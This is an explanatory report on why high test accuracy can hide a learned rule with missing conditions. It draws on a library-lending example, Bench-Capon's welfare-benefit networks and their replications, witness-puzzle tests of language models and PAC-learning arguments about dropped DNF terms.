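# When high accuracy hides an incomplete learned rule

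## What accuracy measures and when it leaves a rule undetermined

Machine learning produces a computer program, called a model, from examples instead of written instructions. A developer collects inputs with their correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly. A high score is good evidence that the model will answer most similar questions correctly, but weaker evidence that it has learned the whole rule behind the answers, because a model can miss a part of the rule that rarely affects the answer and still score almost as well. Researchers have found such gaps in models trained on legal rules, images, sentences and games. The same problem arises for alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend,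 including in situations nobody has tested.

### Training data, test data and error

Suppose a library lends films only to visitors who have a valid card, have nothing overdue and are at least 16 years old. This is the intended rule, which gives the correct answer for every possible visitor. The library wants a model to reproduce the rule from a log of past visits. Each entry in the log records some facts about the visitor and the staff's decision. The entries the developer trains the model on are called training examples. The training distribution is the mix of visitors those examples are drawn from, including how common each kind of visitor is.

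A model could match every training example by storing the answers, so developers set some examples aside and test the model on those. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. The network solved at least 99% of its training problems within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on problems it had not seen stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

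A model's score on held-out examples estimates its average performance on all the inputs that might come from the same source. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), this estimate requires that the test examples be independent of the model, that they be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that there be enough of them. Any broader conclusion, for example that a model which scores well on a set of photographs can recognise objects in general, needs further assumptions that the score cannot establish.

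Learning theory states the quantity exactly. In the notation of Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, f is the intended rule, h is the model's rule and D is a probability distribution over inputs. The error of h is the probability that the two disagree on an input x from D:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D

Accuracy is one minus the error rate. The error rate depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs, so the same model can have a tiny error rate under one distribution and a huge one under another.

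Accuracy also doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. Suppose children with a valid card and nothing overdue make up 2% of the library's visitors. One model leaves out the age condition, so it lends films to all of these children, but it makes no other mistakes. Another has a random fault that reverses 2% of its answers for every kind of visitor. Both have an error rate of 2%, but the first is wrong about these children every time, while the second is wrong about them once in fifty. A bigger test set would measure the error rates more precisely, but they would still be equal.

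### Conditions, terms and decisive cases

Each requirement in the library's rule is a condition. A rule that is met only when all its conditions are met is an AND-rule, or conjunction. Many rules can be met in more than one way. The library might lend to visitors who have a valid card, have nothing overdue and are at least 16, or to visitors who have a valid card, nothing overdue and a parent's signature. A rule that joins several AND-combinations with "or" is a DNF formula (for "disjunctive normal form"), and each combination is a term.

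An input is a decisive case for a condition when the rest of the rule leaves the answer open, so the condition determines it. In the simple AND-rule, the decisive cases for age are the visitors who have a valid card and nothing overdue. Visitors without a card don't help in learning the age condition, because the answer for them is "refuse" at any age. An input can also be decisive for a term. A 12-year-old with a valid card, nothing overdue and a parent's signature is decisive for the second term of the longer rule, because no other term would permit the loan.

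Decisive cases for a condition come in pairs, one where the condition holds and one where it fails. Data must contain both to show the condition's effect, so this report treats data missing either one as lacking decisive cases. The following log of 1,000 invented visits is an example.

| Valid card | Nothing overdue | 16 or over | Entries in the log | Intended rule | Rule without the age condition |
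|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 500 | lend | lend |
| yes | yes | no | 0 | refuse | lend |
| yes | no | yes | 200 | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 50 | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 150 | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 60 | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 30 | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | 10 | refuse | refuse |

The log contains 120 visitors under 16, but each of them had no card or had something overdue, and either was already enough for a refusal. Both rules in the table therefore match all 1,000 entries. This is underdetermination, in which several different rules fit the training data equally well. The number of rules that fit the log doubles with each empty row, reaching 2^k for k empty rows.

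*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) builds a general proof on the fact that a learner cannot tell which of two candidate rules produced the answers if no example falls where the rules disagree. A training procedure may still land on the intended rule, because every procedure favours some kinds of rule over others. In that case the age condition came from the procedure's preference rather than from the log. If the library had lent films to children, it could have produced exactly the same log, and the same model would now be wrong.

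A condition can still be recovered if something in the training signal depends on it, even indirectly. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to predict a row of binary cells in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. That gives eight possible patterns, and Gray withheld the correct answer for one of them wherever it occurred. The missing answer is impossible to work out from a single time step, but two steps determine it completely, because a wrong value in a hidden cell causes errors in the predictions for visible cells one step later. In the library example, a nightly count of the films on the shelves could provide the same kind of indirect evidence, even if the log left out every decision about children with good cards.

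However, a network can fail to find information that is present in its training data. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of Gray's 80 networks recovered the missing answer for the strictest version of the rule. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 recovered it on patterns that had failed at first.

### Three reasons why a condition goes unlearned

The decisive cases are missing from the library's log, perhaps because a notice on the door keeps children with good cards from asking for films. If so, ten more years of visits will add thousands of entries but none of these cases. The missing information has to come from outside the log, for example from staff who write down what they would decide for such a child.

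Decisive cases can also occur in the distribution but only rarely. György and colleagues give an example with two rules that compare binary numbers of equal length. One rule answers "yes" if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and the other only if it is strictly greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion draws if each number has 32 digits and all inputs are equally likely. A learner will practically never see a case that separates the rules, even though every input can occur, "yes" and "no" are almost balanced, and both rules are simple.

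Their theorem relates the number of examples needed to p, the smallest probability with which any two candidate rules disagree. For any learner given fewer than 1/(2p) examples, there is at least one candidate rule that it has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify. If the two closest rules disagree on one input in 10,000, the threshold is 5,000 examples. More data helps here, unlike in the case of an empty row, but collecting enough can be impractical. Servedio mentions rare "corner cases" as a reason why PAC learning, the standard theory of learning, allows a small error instead of requiring a perfect rule.

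Another feature may also give the same answers as the condition throughout training. Suppose every visitor under 16 carries a red card and everyone else a blue one. Even if the log contains many children with good cards who were correctly refused, a model that checks the card's colour instead of the visitor's age will match all of those refusals. It will fail when the library issues new cards that don't follow this colour scheme. The log is missing inputs here too (children with blue cards and adults with red ones), but the gap is harder to notice because the model uses colour in place of the condition.

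*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an example of this situation using pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and by position. People would use shape, but a standard fully connected network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other places. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which scores well on the training distribution but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. The model without the age condition also uses a shortcut.

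In the stars and moons example, the shortcut and the intended rule are equally accurate. In other cases, the shortcut is more accurate. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Such a mark can reflect knowledge that is not in the photograph, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this conflict between accuracy and the intended rule from underdetermination, which they call underspecification. Under a conflict, networks trained the same way should all show the same defect. The researchers instead found that networks differing only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, scored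 equally on ordinary tests but behaved clearly differently on specially designed ones.

### Ordinary test sets and targeted tests

Developers usually get a test set by splitting one collection of data at random, so the test set has the same gaps as the collection. If the log contains no children with a good card, or only children with red cards, the same will be true of the test set. Rare cases are often missing too. If a condition decides the outcome for only one visitor in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 visitors has roughly a 90% chance of containing no such visitor.

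A targeted test can expose the gap. It contains only decisive cases for one condition, so only a model that learned the condition scores well. For the library's age condition, the test could consist of 50 adults and 50 children, all with valid cards and nothing overdue. A model that had not learned this condition would lend to all of them and score 50%, however accurate it was on ordinary visitors. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) built tests of this kind for legal rules, including a welfare-benefit rule from a 1993 experiment, and compared them to the unit tests programmers use to check one component at a time.

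Aviation engineers had arrived at much the same idea for ordinary software. A NASA (2001) tutorial on testing the most safety-critical aircraft programs considers the expression "A or B". Testing it once with only A true and once with both false produces both possible results, but does not distinguish "A or B" from plain "A". The standard therefore requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. For n conditions this takes at least n+1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n. At 100 tests a second, testing all combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years.

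For the library, four tests are enough to catch any rule that merely drops a condition. One visitor meets all three conditions, and the other three each fail a different one. Passing these tests does not prove that the model has the intended rule, because they cover only half of the table's eight rows and 16 different rules would pass. One of the 16 would lend a film to a 12-year-old with overdue items and no card. Testers could easily miss this case because human staff would not make that mistake.

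*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "keystone" as a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. Exams for people can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good keystone excludes them all. A language model may answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong if it can misunderstand in ways that people do not. A targeted test similarly depends on which wrong rules its designer took seriously. It provides strong evidence about the condition it targets and much weaker evidence about other conditions.

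### Two senses of having learned a rule

"The model learned the rule" can mean that the model gives the same output as the rule on every input, including inputs that never occur in training, which György and colleagues call exact learning. It can also mean that the computation inside the model represents the rule's conditions and combines them as the rule does. Philosophers of language have long made a similar distinction between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour guided by it. Two different grammars may permit the same sentences, so a record of the sentences is not enough to determine which grammar a speaker uses.

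Networks with matching outputs can differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. The finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so no case is left untested. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations. The researchers trained another network in the conventional way to draw the same skull. The parts of the bred network followed regularities of the picture, such as its symmetry, whereas the trained network assembled the image from disorderly fragments. This difference does not affect the skull they draw, but it affects what happens when someone changes the networks' internal numbers. The bred network then tends to produce meaningful variations of the picture,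 and the trained one much less so.

These networks are tiny, and Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that their findings extend to large models. Sheppard and colleagues have since added some evidence that internal order matters for learning. They trained a helper network to compress the internal activity of a main network, and rewarded the main network for being easy to compress. On division modulo 97, the main network reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Both versions eventually reached that accuracy, so the result is more about how quickly a network generalises than whether it does.

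For the legal rule, the logical formulas, the images, the sentences and the symbol sequences, "learned" means that the model's outputs match the rule's, so a single wrong answer shows that the model has not learned the rule exactly. "Learned" refers to internal computation when researchers look inside a network, and also when they study trained agents and language models, where the dispute is over what goal, if any, produces the good behaviour.

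## A welfare-benefit rule of which networks missed two conditions

In the early 1990s, neural networks were a fashionable way to build programs that decide legal cases, because a network could learn from past decisions without an expert analysing the law. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) asked whether a network that decides cases correctly has also found the rule behind them. He invented a welfare benefit so that he could check the answer, which nobody could have done with a real and poorly understood area of law.

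### The rule and the networks' scores

The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant has to meet six conditions:

- The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
- The claimant is the patient's spouse.
- The claimant is not absent from the UK.
- The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
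- The hospital is within 50 miles if the patient is staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve facts about a claimant are enough to apply this rule. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant numbers to every case to test whether they would interfere with the networks' learning.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of which met every condition. The other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200. The program made each group fail a different condition and filled in everything else at random, so a claimant made to fail the spouse condition might also be 30 years old, rich and abroad. When Steging and colleagues later generated data in the same way, the ineligible claimants failed 4.1 of the six conditions on average.

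Bench-Capon trained three networks with one, two and three hidden layers, the layers of units between a network's inputs and its output. On 2,000 new cases from the same program, they scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%. He thought this accuracy might be good enough even for legal use.

### How the networks treated age and distance

To test what the networks had learned about the age condition, Bench-Capon created claimants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100, once for men and once for women. The networks output a number between 0 (refuse) and 1 (pay), so the output should jump from 0 to 1 at age 60 for women and 65 for men.

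The output of the networks with one and two hidden layers barely changed with age and stayed close to 1, so they would have paid the benefit to a child. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but it started paying at far too young an age and put the difference between men and women at 15 years instead of five. It also had the lowest score on the ordinary test, so anyone who picked the most accurate of the three networks would have got one that ignored age.

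All three networks' output stayed close to 1 at every distance, for both in-patients and out-patients. Bench-Capon then tried a test set in which each ineligible claimant failed only one condition. The networks' accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

### Why four conditions are nearly enough

Bench-Capon explained the high scores with arithmetic. Suppose a network tests only the spouse condition and ignores the others. It correctly rejects the 200 claimants that the program generated to fail that condition. The other 1,000 ineligible claimants have a random entry for "spouse", and about half of them also fail the condition, so the network correctly rejects about 700 of the 1,200 ineligible claimants in total. It also accepts all 1,200 eligible claimants, because they all meet the spouse condition.

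A network that has learned two conditions refuses the 400 claimants made to fail one or the other. Half of the remaining 800 fail the first condition by chance, and half of the 400 left fail the second, so the network refuses 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 claimants. A network that has learned three conditions refuses 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125, and one that has learned four refuses 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175. In general, a network that has learned k of the six conditions wrongly pays (6 − k) × 200 / 2^k claimants.

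| Conditions known | Correct refusals (of 1,200) | Wrongly paid | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 25 | 99.0% |
| 5 | about 1,194 | about 6 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0 | 100% |

Bench-Capon put the accuracy achievable with only four conditions at 98.95%, very close to what his networks scored. Learning the fifth condition would have raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point, and learning the sixth by about a quarter of a point.

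The calculation assumes that half of the remaining claimants fail each condition. This is right for the spouse condition, which the program decides at random with equal odds, but too low for some of the others. Only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records contain at least four paid years, so a random record fails 81% of the time. Bench-Capon did not publish all of his ranges, but with the ones Steging and colleagues chose, random claimants fail the capital condition 70% of the time and the age condition about 62% of the time. At these rates, a network that ignored age and distance but applied the other four conditions perfectly would wrongly pay about 6 claimants instead of 25 and score 99.8%, so the two conditions probably mattered even less to the score than Bench-Capon calculated.

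With the same ranges, a set of 2,400 training cases contains on average only about one claimant who fails the distance condition alone, and between one and two who fail the age condition alone. A network that ignores either condition can therefore still fit almost all of its training data.

### The replication

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and networks of the same sizes. They generated new data and trained new networks 50 times. They also turned Bench-Capon's plots into targeted tests for age and distance, with 40,000 cases each. The table gives averages over the 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer. In the "original mix", ineligible claimants could fail several conditions, while in "single-failure" each failed exactly one.

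| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, original mix | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 cases, original mix | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 cases, single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

After training on 2,400 cases of the original mix, networks of all three depths scored about 99% on the ordinary test, 50 to 53% on the age test and 50% on the distance test. A model that pays everybody also scores 50% on the distance test, so the networks had in effect ignored that condition. On the age test, the same model scores only 42.5%, because fewer than half of those claimants are old enough, so the networks must have refused a few of the people who were too young.

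Training on 50,000 cases cut the error on the ordinary test from 1% to 0.2%, but the network still misclassified four in ten claimants on the age test and more than a third on the distance test. By the calculation above, this larger training set contains only about 29 claimants who fail the age condition alone and 22 who fail the distance condition alone.

The networks had not fully learned the four conditions they appeared to know, either. Half of the claimants in the replication's single-failure test are eligible, so a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would score 83%. After training on 2,400 cases of the original mix, the networks scored only 71 to 73%. In *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis from the same research group, Rijsbosch (2021) built targeted tests for all six conditions and found that the networks had not fully learned any of them. They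 scored 84 to 89% on the spouse and absence conditions, 79 to 81% on capital, 77 to 78% on contributions, 59 to 63% on age and about 50% on distance.

*Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) gives almost exactly this order of difficulty for the six conditions. Rarity alone can't explain it, because training cases that fail only the spouse condition are about as rare as those that fail only the distance condition. A more likely reason is that being a spouse is related to the outcome on its own. Everyone who isn't a spouse is refused, so a network can learn this connection from hundreds of cases that are not decisive. Distance alone is not related to the outcome. Living 80 miles away qualifies the spouse of an out-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an in-patient, so a network has to combine distance with patient type before either helps it predict the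 outcome.

Which conditions are missed also depends on the learning method. Steging and colleagues describe how other researchers used a program called HeRo to extract explicit rules from Bench-Capon's data. The resulting rules were highly accurate but omitted the contributions condition, which the neural networks had partly learned.

Rijsbosch also tried some standard remedies while keeping the original mix. Adding units to the networks raised the single-failure score from about 74% to around 80% at most. Removing all 52 irrelevant inputs raised it to about 85%, and adding much more training data raised it to about 90%.

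Steging and colleagues had more success when they reduced the rule to the age and distance conditions and removed the irrelevant inputs. Networks with two and three hidden layers, trained on 50,000 cases in which claimants could fail one condition or both, then scored at least 98% on every test, so they can evidently represent the two conditions. Decisive cases are also far more common with only two conditions to fail. Roughly 11,000 of the 50,000 claimants fail exactly one condition, compared with a few hundred under the full rule.

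### Retraining on single-failure cases

Bench-Capon had tried to fix this himself by retraining his networks on 1,200 eligible claimants and 1,200 who failed exactly one condition, with an equal number failing each condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two scored 99.25% and 99.00% on the original test, almost the same as before, but their scores on single-failure cases rose to about 98%.

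Their plots also improved but were still not correct. The network he plotted now treated women as eligible from age 45 and men from age 50, so the five-year difference was right but both thresholds were 15 years too low. For distance, the line for in-patients was almost exact, while the line for out-patients turned at about 40 miles instead of 50.

In the replication, single-failure training raised the age and distance scores from around 50% to about 86%, even with only 2,400 cases. Those scores were more than 20 points higher than with 50,000 cases of the original mix, so the choice of cases mattered more than their number. But accuracy on the ordinary test fell, from 99.0% to 96.1% with the small training set and from 99.8% to 99.6% with the large one, so a developer who compared the networks on that test alone would have kept the one that had learned less of the rule.

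Whether a real archive of claims would cause the same problem depends on who applies. Bench-Capon argued that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, though he cautioned that this requires some understanding of the conditions. Refused claimants would then mostly fail one or two conditions by a small margin, as in the single-failure data. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, regard the original mix as more realistic because nobody controls how real cases fail. Neither paper includes a test on real claims that would settle the question. Like the library's log, an archive could also be worse than both kinds of data if nobody below the age limit applies.

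### Other legal rules

Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real law, the part of the Dutch civil code that determines when people must repair damage they have caused. Among other things, the act must be unlawful and imputable to the person, meaning that it results from their fault or from a cause for which the law or common opinion holds them answerable. The researchers reduced the law to five conditions and ten yes-or-no facts. This gives 1,024 possible cases, of which 112 create a duty to repair.

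Networks trained on 5,000 examples, enough to cover the possible cases, learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about 35% of the possible cases, still scored 98 to 99% on the ordinary test. The targeted test for imputability has 128 cases, and in 16 of them the act is not imputable. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of such cases. Their accuracy figures for the same test, 91 to 94%, imply a lower error rate of roughly 45 to 70%, given that the networks answered the other 112 cases correctly. Even the lower rate is far higher than a score of 98% on the ordinary test would suggest.

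The ordinary test could hardly have detected the problem. Half of its cases involve no duty to repair, and only 16 of the 912 possible cases of that kind depend on imputability alone. A network that ignored imputability completely would lose about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

Rijsbosch based another rule on the conditions for Dutch childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authorities had wrongly pursued thousands of families for benefit fraud, and had used a self-learning model to select suspicious applications. Rijsbosch could not reproduce that model, so the experiment doesn't explain the scandal, but it does extend Bench-Capon's result to conditions from a real benefit. The best network, trained on 28,000 cases, scored 98.6% on the ordinary test but only 63% on a condition that combines nationality with residence permits. Single-failure training raised the 63% to 91%.

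From the tort-law experiment, Steging and colleagues derived a method with three steps:

1. Measure the model's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to design a targeted test for each condition of interest.
3. Judge what the model has learned by its results on those tests.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, add a fourth step, retraining the model on data that address the weaknesses found. They applied all four steps to the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had helped turn this right into a rule with five issues and 32 yes-or-no facts. The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

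Networks trained on 5,000 artificial cases scored 99.5 on the ordinary test but only 93.1 and 94.9 on the two most complicated issues. Single-failure training raised these two scores to 98.3 and 99.1, and the ordinary score also rose slightly. The advantage of single-failure training was largest for small training sets. It persisted when the researchers deleted facts from the training cases, and when they reversed facts at random, as long as they reversed fewer than about 30%.

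### What explanation tools could detect

A tool for finding which facts a network uses could save the effort of building targeted tests. Bench-Capon tried a simple version by training a network in reverse, from the decision to the facts about the claimant. Facts that matter should come out far from the neutral value of 0.5. "Spouse" came out at 0.995 and "absent" at 0.016, as he had hoped. However, two irrelevant inputs deviated more than sex did, while distance and patient type stayed fairly close to 0.5. He pointed out that this method could not be expected to detect distance and patient type, since an eligible claimant can have any distance and either patient type, provided the combination is right.

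Steging and colleagues repeated the attempt with two widely used modern tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide credit for a network's output among its inputs. LIME makes many small changes to one case, records how the network's answers change, and fits a simple model to the results.

SHAP revealed the flaw in networks trained on 2,400 cases of the original mix. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 most important inputs, and distance ranked no higher than the irrelevant numbers. For networks trained on 50,000 cases, SHAP gave patient type and distance high importance, as it should for a network that had learned the rule, yet these networks scored only about 64 to 67% on the distance test. Sex still had little influence, but that is expected because it matters only for people between 60 and 65. The LIME results that the researchers checked agreed with SHAP,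 so anyone relying on the two tools would have had no reason to doubt the networks trained on 50,000 cases.

The tools did not reveal the flaw because they measure how much an input affects the output. A network can give distance a lot of weight and still combine it wrongly with patient type. It is therefore a useful warning when an input that ought to matter has low importance, but high importance does not show that the network uses the input correctly. Rijsbosch saw the same thing with the childcare rule, where SHAP showed that the network used every relevant input, although the network had learned two of the conditions badly.

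### Knowing the rule in advance

Both the targeted tests and the single-failure training data depend on knowing the intended rule. Bench-Capon knew that the networks had missed conditions only because he had written the conditions himself. Otherwise, he observed, there would have been no way to tell that the four they had found were incomplete. Even in the retrained network, the internal numbers did not indicate that sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant inputs. He had to suspect a connection between sex and age before he could look for it.

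This raises the question of why anyone would train a network on a rule they can already write down. Steging and colleagues concede that in their human-rights experiment, where they knew the complete rule, a program that applied it would have outperformed the networks.

The method is more useful when people know part of a rule. A benefits office that knows the age limit but is unsure of the other conditions can take claimants it has already accepted, change their ages in the file to fall outside the limit, and see whether the model now refuses them. These claimants must have met all the other conditions, including any that nobody has written down, so age alone should decide the altered cases. Procedures like this cannot test a condition that nobody suspects. Bench-Capon similarly thought that analysing the networks themselves could help to check and refine a hypothesis about the rule, but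 not necessarily to form one.

### Witness puzzles for language models

The same researchers turned to language models in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025). They did not train these models, so they could not count decisive cases in the training data or change the mix. They could still generate tests from a rule they wrote, which was to believe a witness unless there is testimony that the witness is lying.

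In the simplest puzzles, each witness accuses the one before. In the harder ones, several people accuse the first witness, and others may accuse the accusers. The first witness should be believed only if every accusation against them fails, so this is again an AND-rule, with one condition per accuser. In one example, Bob and Charlie both call Alice a liar, and Dan calls Charlie a liar. Nobody disputes Bob's testimony, so Alice should not be believed. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the chain from Dan through Charlie to Alice, left Bob out of its final reasoning and concluded that Alice was telling the truth. It gave the right answer when the same statements appeared in a different order.

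Accuracy was also a poor measure here. Only 8.85% of the 2,540 harder puzzles had the answer "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 91%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the six models tested on the full set, scored 86.8%. When the researchers shuffled the statements, its accuracy rose to 89.7% but its Matthews correlation fell from 48.7 to 32.3. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 91.6%, but the researchers ran it only on 262 puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude had got wrong. In all 22 of its mistakes, it accepted a witness it should have rejected.

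These models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Their errors are also harder to interpret than those of Bench-Capon's networks. The models sometimes solved one puzzle and failed another that had the same structure but different names and statements. A model whose only fault was a missing condition should fail both. The researchers suggest that particular names or statements may have triggered the errors, but they did not control for randomness in the models' answers, which could produce the same pattern.

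## Why a learner of logical formulas can leave out rare terms

The welfare networks could ignore two conditions while losing almost no accuracy because very few claimants failed either of them alone. For any rule built from "and" and "or", we can calculate how much accuracy is lost by leaving out a part, regardless of the rule's subject or the learning method. The same calculation shows that a test without errors proves little about rare cases.

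### PAC learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out the standard theory of learning from examples in 1984. In the modern version that Servedio describes, a learner receives examples drawn independently from a distribution D, each with the correct answer. The learner does not know D. It knows only that the intended rule f belongs to some class, such as all AND-rules over a given list of facts. From the examples it must produce a rule h, and two numbers define success:

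- ε (epsilon) is the highest error rate that h may have on inputs from D.
- δ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability that the learner misses this target.

The learner must therefore achieve error(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a rule is "probably approximately correct", which gives PAC learning its name. The δ allows for samples that are unrepresentative by bad luck, such as one where the learner draws the same kind of visitor a thousand times in a row.

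An algorithm PAC-learns a class only if it succeeds for every rule in the class, every distribution D and every positive ε and δ. However, the training examples and the inputs used to test h come from the same D. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah but may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest. The definition also doesn't restrict which inputs h gets wrong, so all of its errors may involve a single condition or term.

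### The elimination algorithm

Valiant gave a simple algorithm for learning AND-rules. It starts with every possible requirement, including contradictory ones, and removes any that an accepted example doesn't meet. Suppose the library records four facts about each visitor: whether they have a valid card, have nothing overdue, are 16 or over, and live in town. The algorithm starts with eight requirements, because for each fact it includes one requirement that the fact be true and another that it be false.

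| Visitor who received a film | Requirements struck out | Requirements left |
|---|---|---|
| valid card, nothing overdue, 16 or over, lives in town | no card, something overdue, under 16, lives elsewhere | valid card, nothing overdue, 16 or over, lives in town |
| valid card, nothing overdue, 16 or over, lives elsewhere | lives in town | valid card, nothing overdue, 16 or over |

After two examples, the algorithm has the intended rule. It never removes a condition that belongs in the rule, because everyone who received a film met all of those conditions. Its only possible mistake is to keep a condition that doesn't belong and so refuse someone who should get a film.

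A short argument gives the number of examples needed. Call a candidate rule bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule gives the right answer on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is the set of candidate rules and |H| their number, the probability that any bad rule matches all the examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

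m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

An AND-rule can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so four facts allow 3^4 = 81 rules. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 740 examples. Twenty facts allow almost 3.5 billion rules but need only about 2,500 examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules. Halving the allowed error, ε, doubles the number of examples needed.

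The PAC bound covers any method that picks a candidate rule matching all the examples, and two methods with the same guarantee can disagree about a condition. In the library log with no decisive cases for age, everyone who received a film was at least 16, so the elimination algorithm would keep the age condition. A method that looks for the shortest matching rule would drop it, because "valid card and nothing overdue" fits the log equally well.

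### What a missing term costs

Let f be a DNF formula with s terms, and let the inputs come from any distribution D. A learner can leave out every sufficiently rare term and still satisfy the PAC criterion:

1. Remove each term that a random input meets with probability at most ε/s, and call the shortened formula f′.
2. Removing a way to be accepted can only make a rule stricter, so f′ accepts nothing that f rejects.
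3. The two formulas therefore disagree only on inputs that f accepts and f′ rejects, and each of these inputs meets at least one removed term.
4. There are at most s removed terms, and an input meets each with probability at most ε/s. The probability of meeting any of them is at most s × ε/s = ε.

The proof uses the worst case, in which no input meets two terms at once. Dropping one term lowers accuracy by exactly the probability that an input meets that term and no other, which is often much smaller than in the worst case. Suppose 4% of the library's visitors have a valid card, nothing overdue and a parent's signature, but most of them are 16 or 17 and so qualify by age anyway. If only 0.3% of visitors depend on the signature, a model that ignores signatures loses 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

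When inputs are uniform, meaning that each fact is independently true or false with equal probability, an input meets a term of k conditions with probability 2^(−k). The proof allows a learner to drop any term for which 2^(−k) ≤ ε/s, or equivalently k ≥ log2(s/ε).

With s = 10 terms and a permitted error of ε = 0.01, the threshold is log2(1,000), or about 9.97, so the learner can leave out terms with ten or more conditions. A uniform random input satisfies a ten-condition term with probability 1/1,024. If all ten terms are this long, the learner can drop the entire formula, answer "no" to every input, and still be right at least 99% of the time.

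Karsten Verbeurgt used this fact in a 1990 algorithm for learning DNF formulas from uniform examples. The algorithm saves time by working only with short terms. With 30 facts, about 206 trillion terms are possible, but only about 9 billion have nine or fewer conditions. The algorithm deliberately leaves out rare terms, and the errors this causes stay within the permitted limit.

Long terms can be common when the inputs aren't uniformly distributed. For example, most of the library's visitors might satisfy a term with 20 conditions if most people have a card, have no unpaid fines, have never damaged a film and so on. Dropping a term loses little accuracy if the term seldom decides an answer, and its length predicts this only when the inputs are close to uniform.

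*DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that makes the loss visible. It divides the number of inputs on which two rules disagree by the number that the intended rule accepts, instead of by the number of all inputs. The model that always answers "no" then has an error of 100%. The method also needs a supply of accepted inputs, because random inputs would almost never reveal anything about a rule that accepts so few. A developer whose model should rarely answer "yes" could do something similar by testing it on known positive cases.

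### What a missing condition costs

Dropping one condition from an AND-rule changes the answer only for inputs that fail that condition and meet all the others, so the accuracy lost is exactly the probability that an input fails that condition alone. In the welfare data, about one case in 2,400 failed only the distance condition, so ignoring it lowers accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points.

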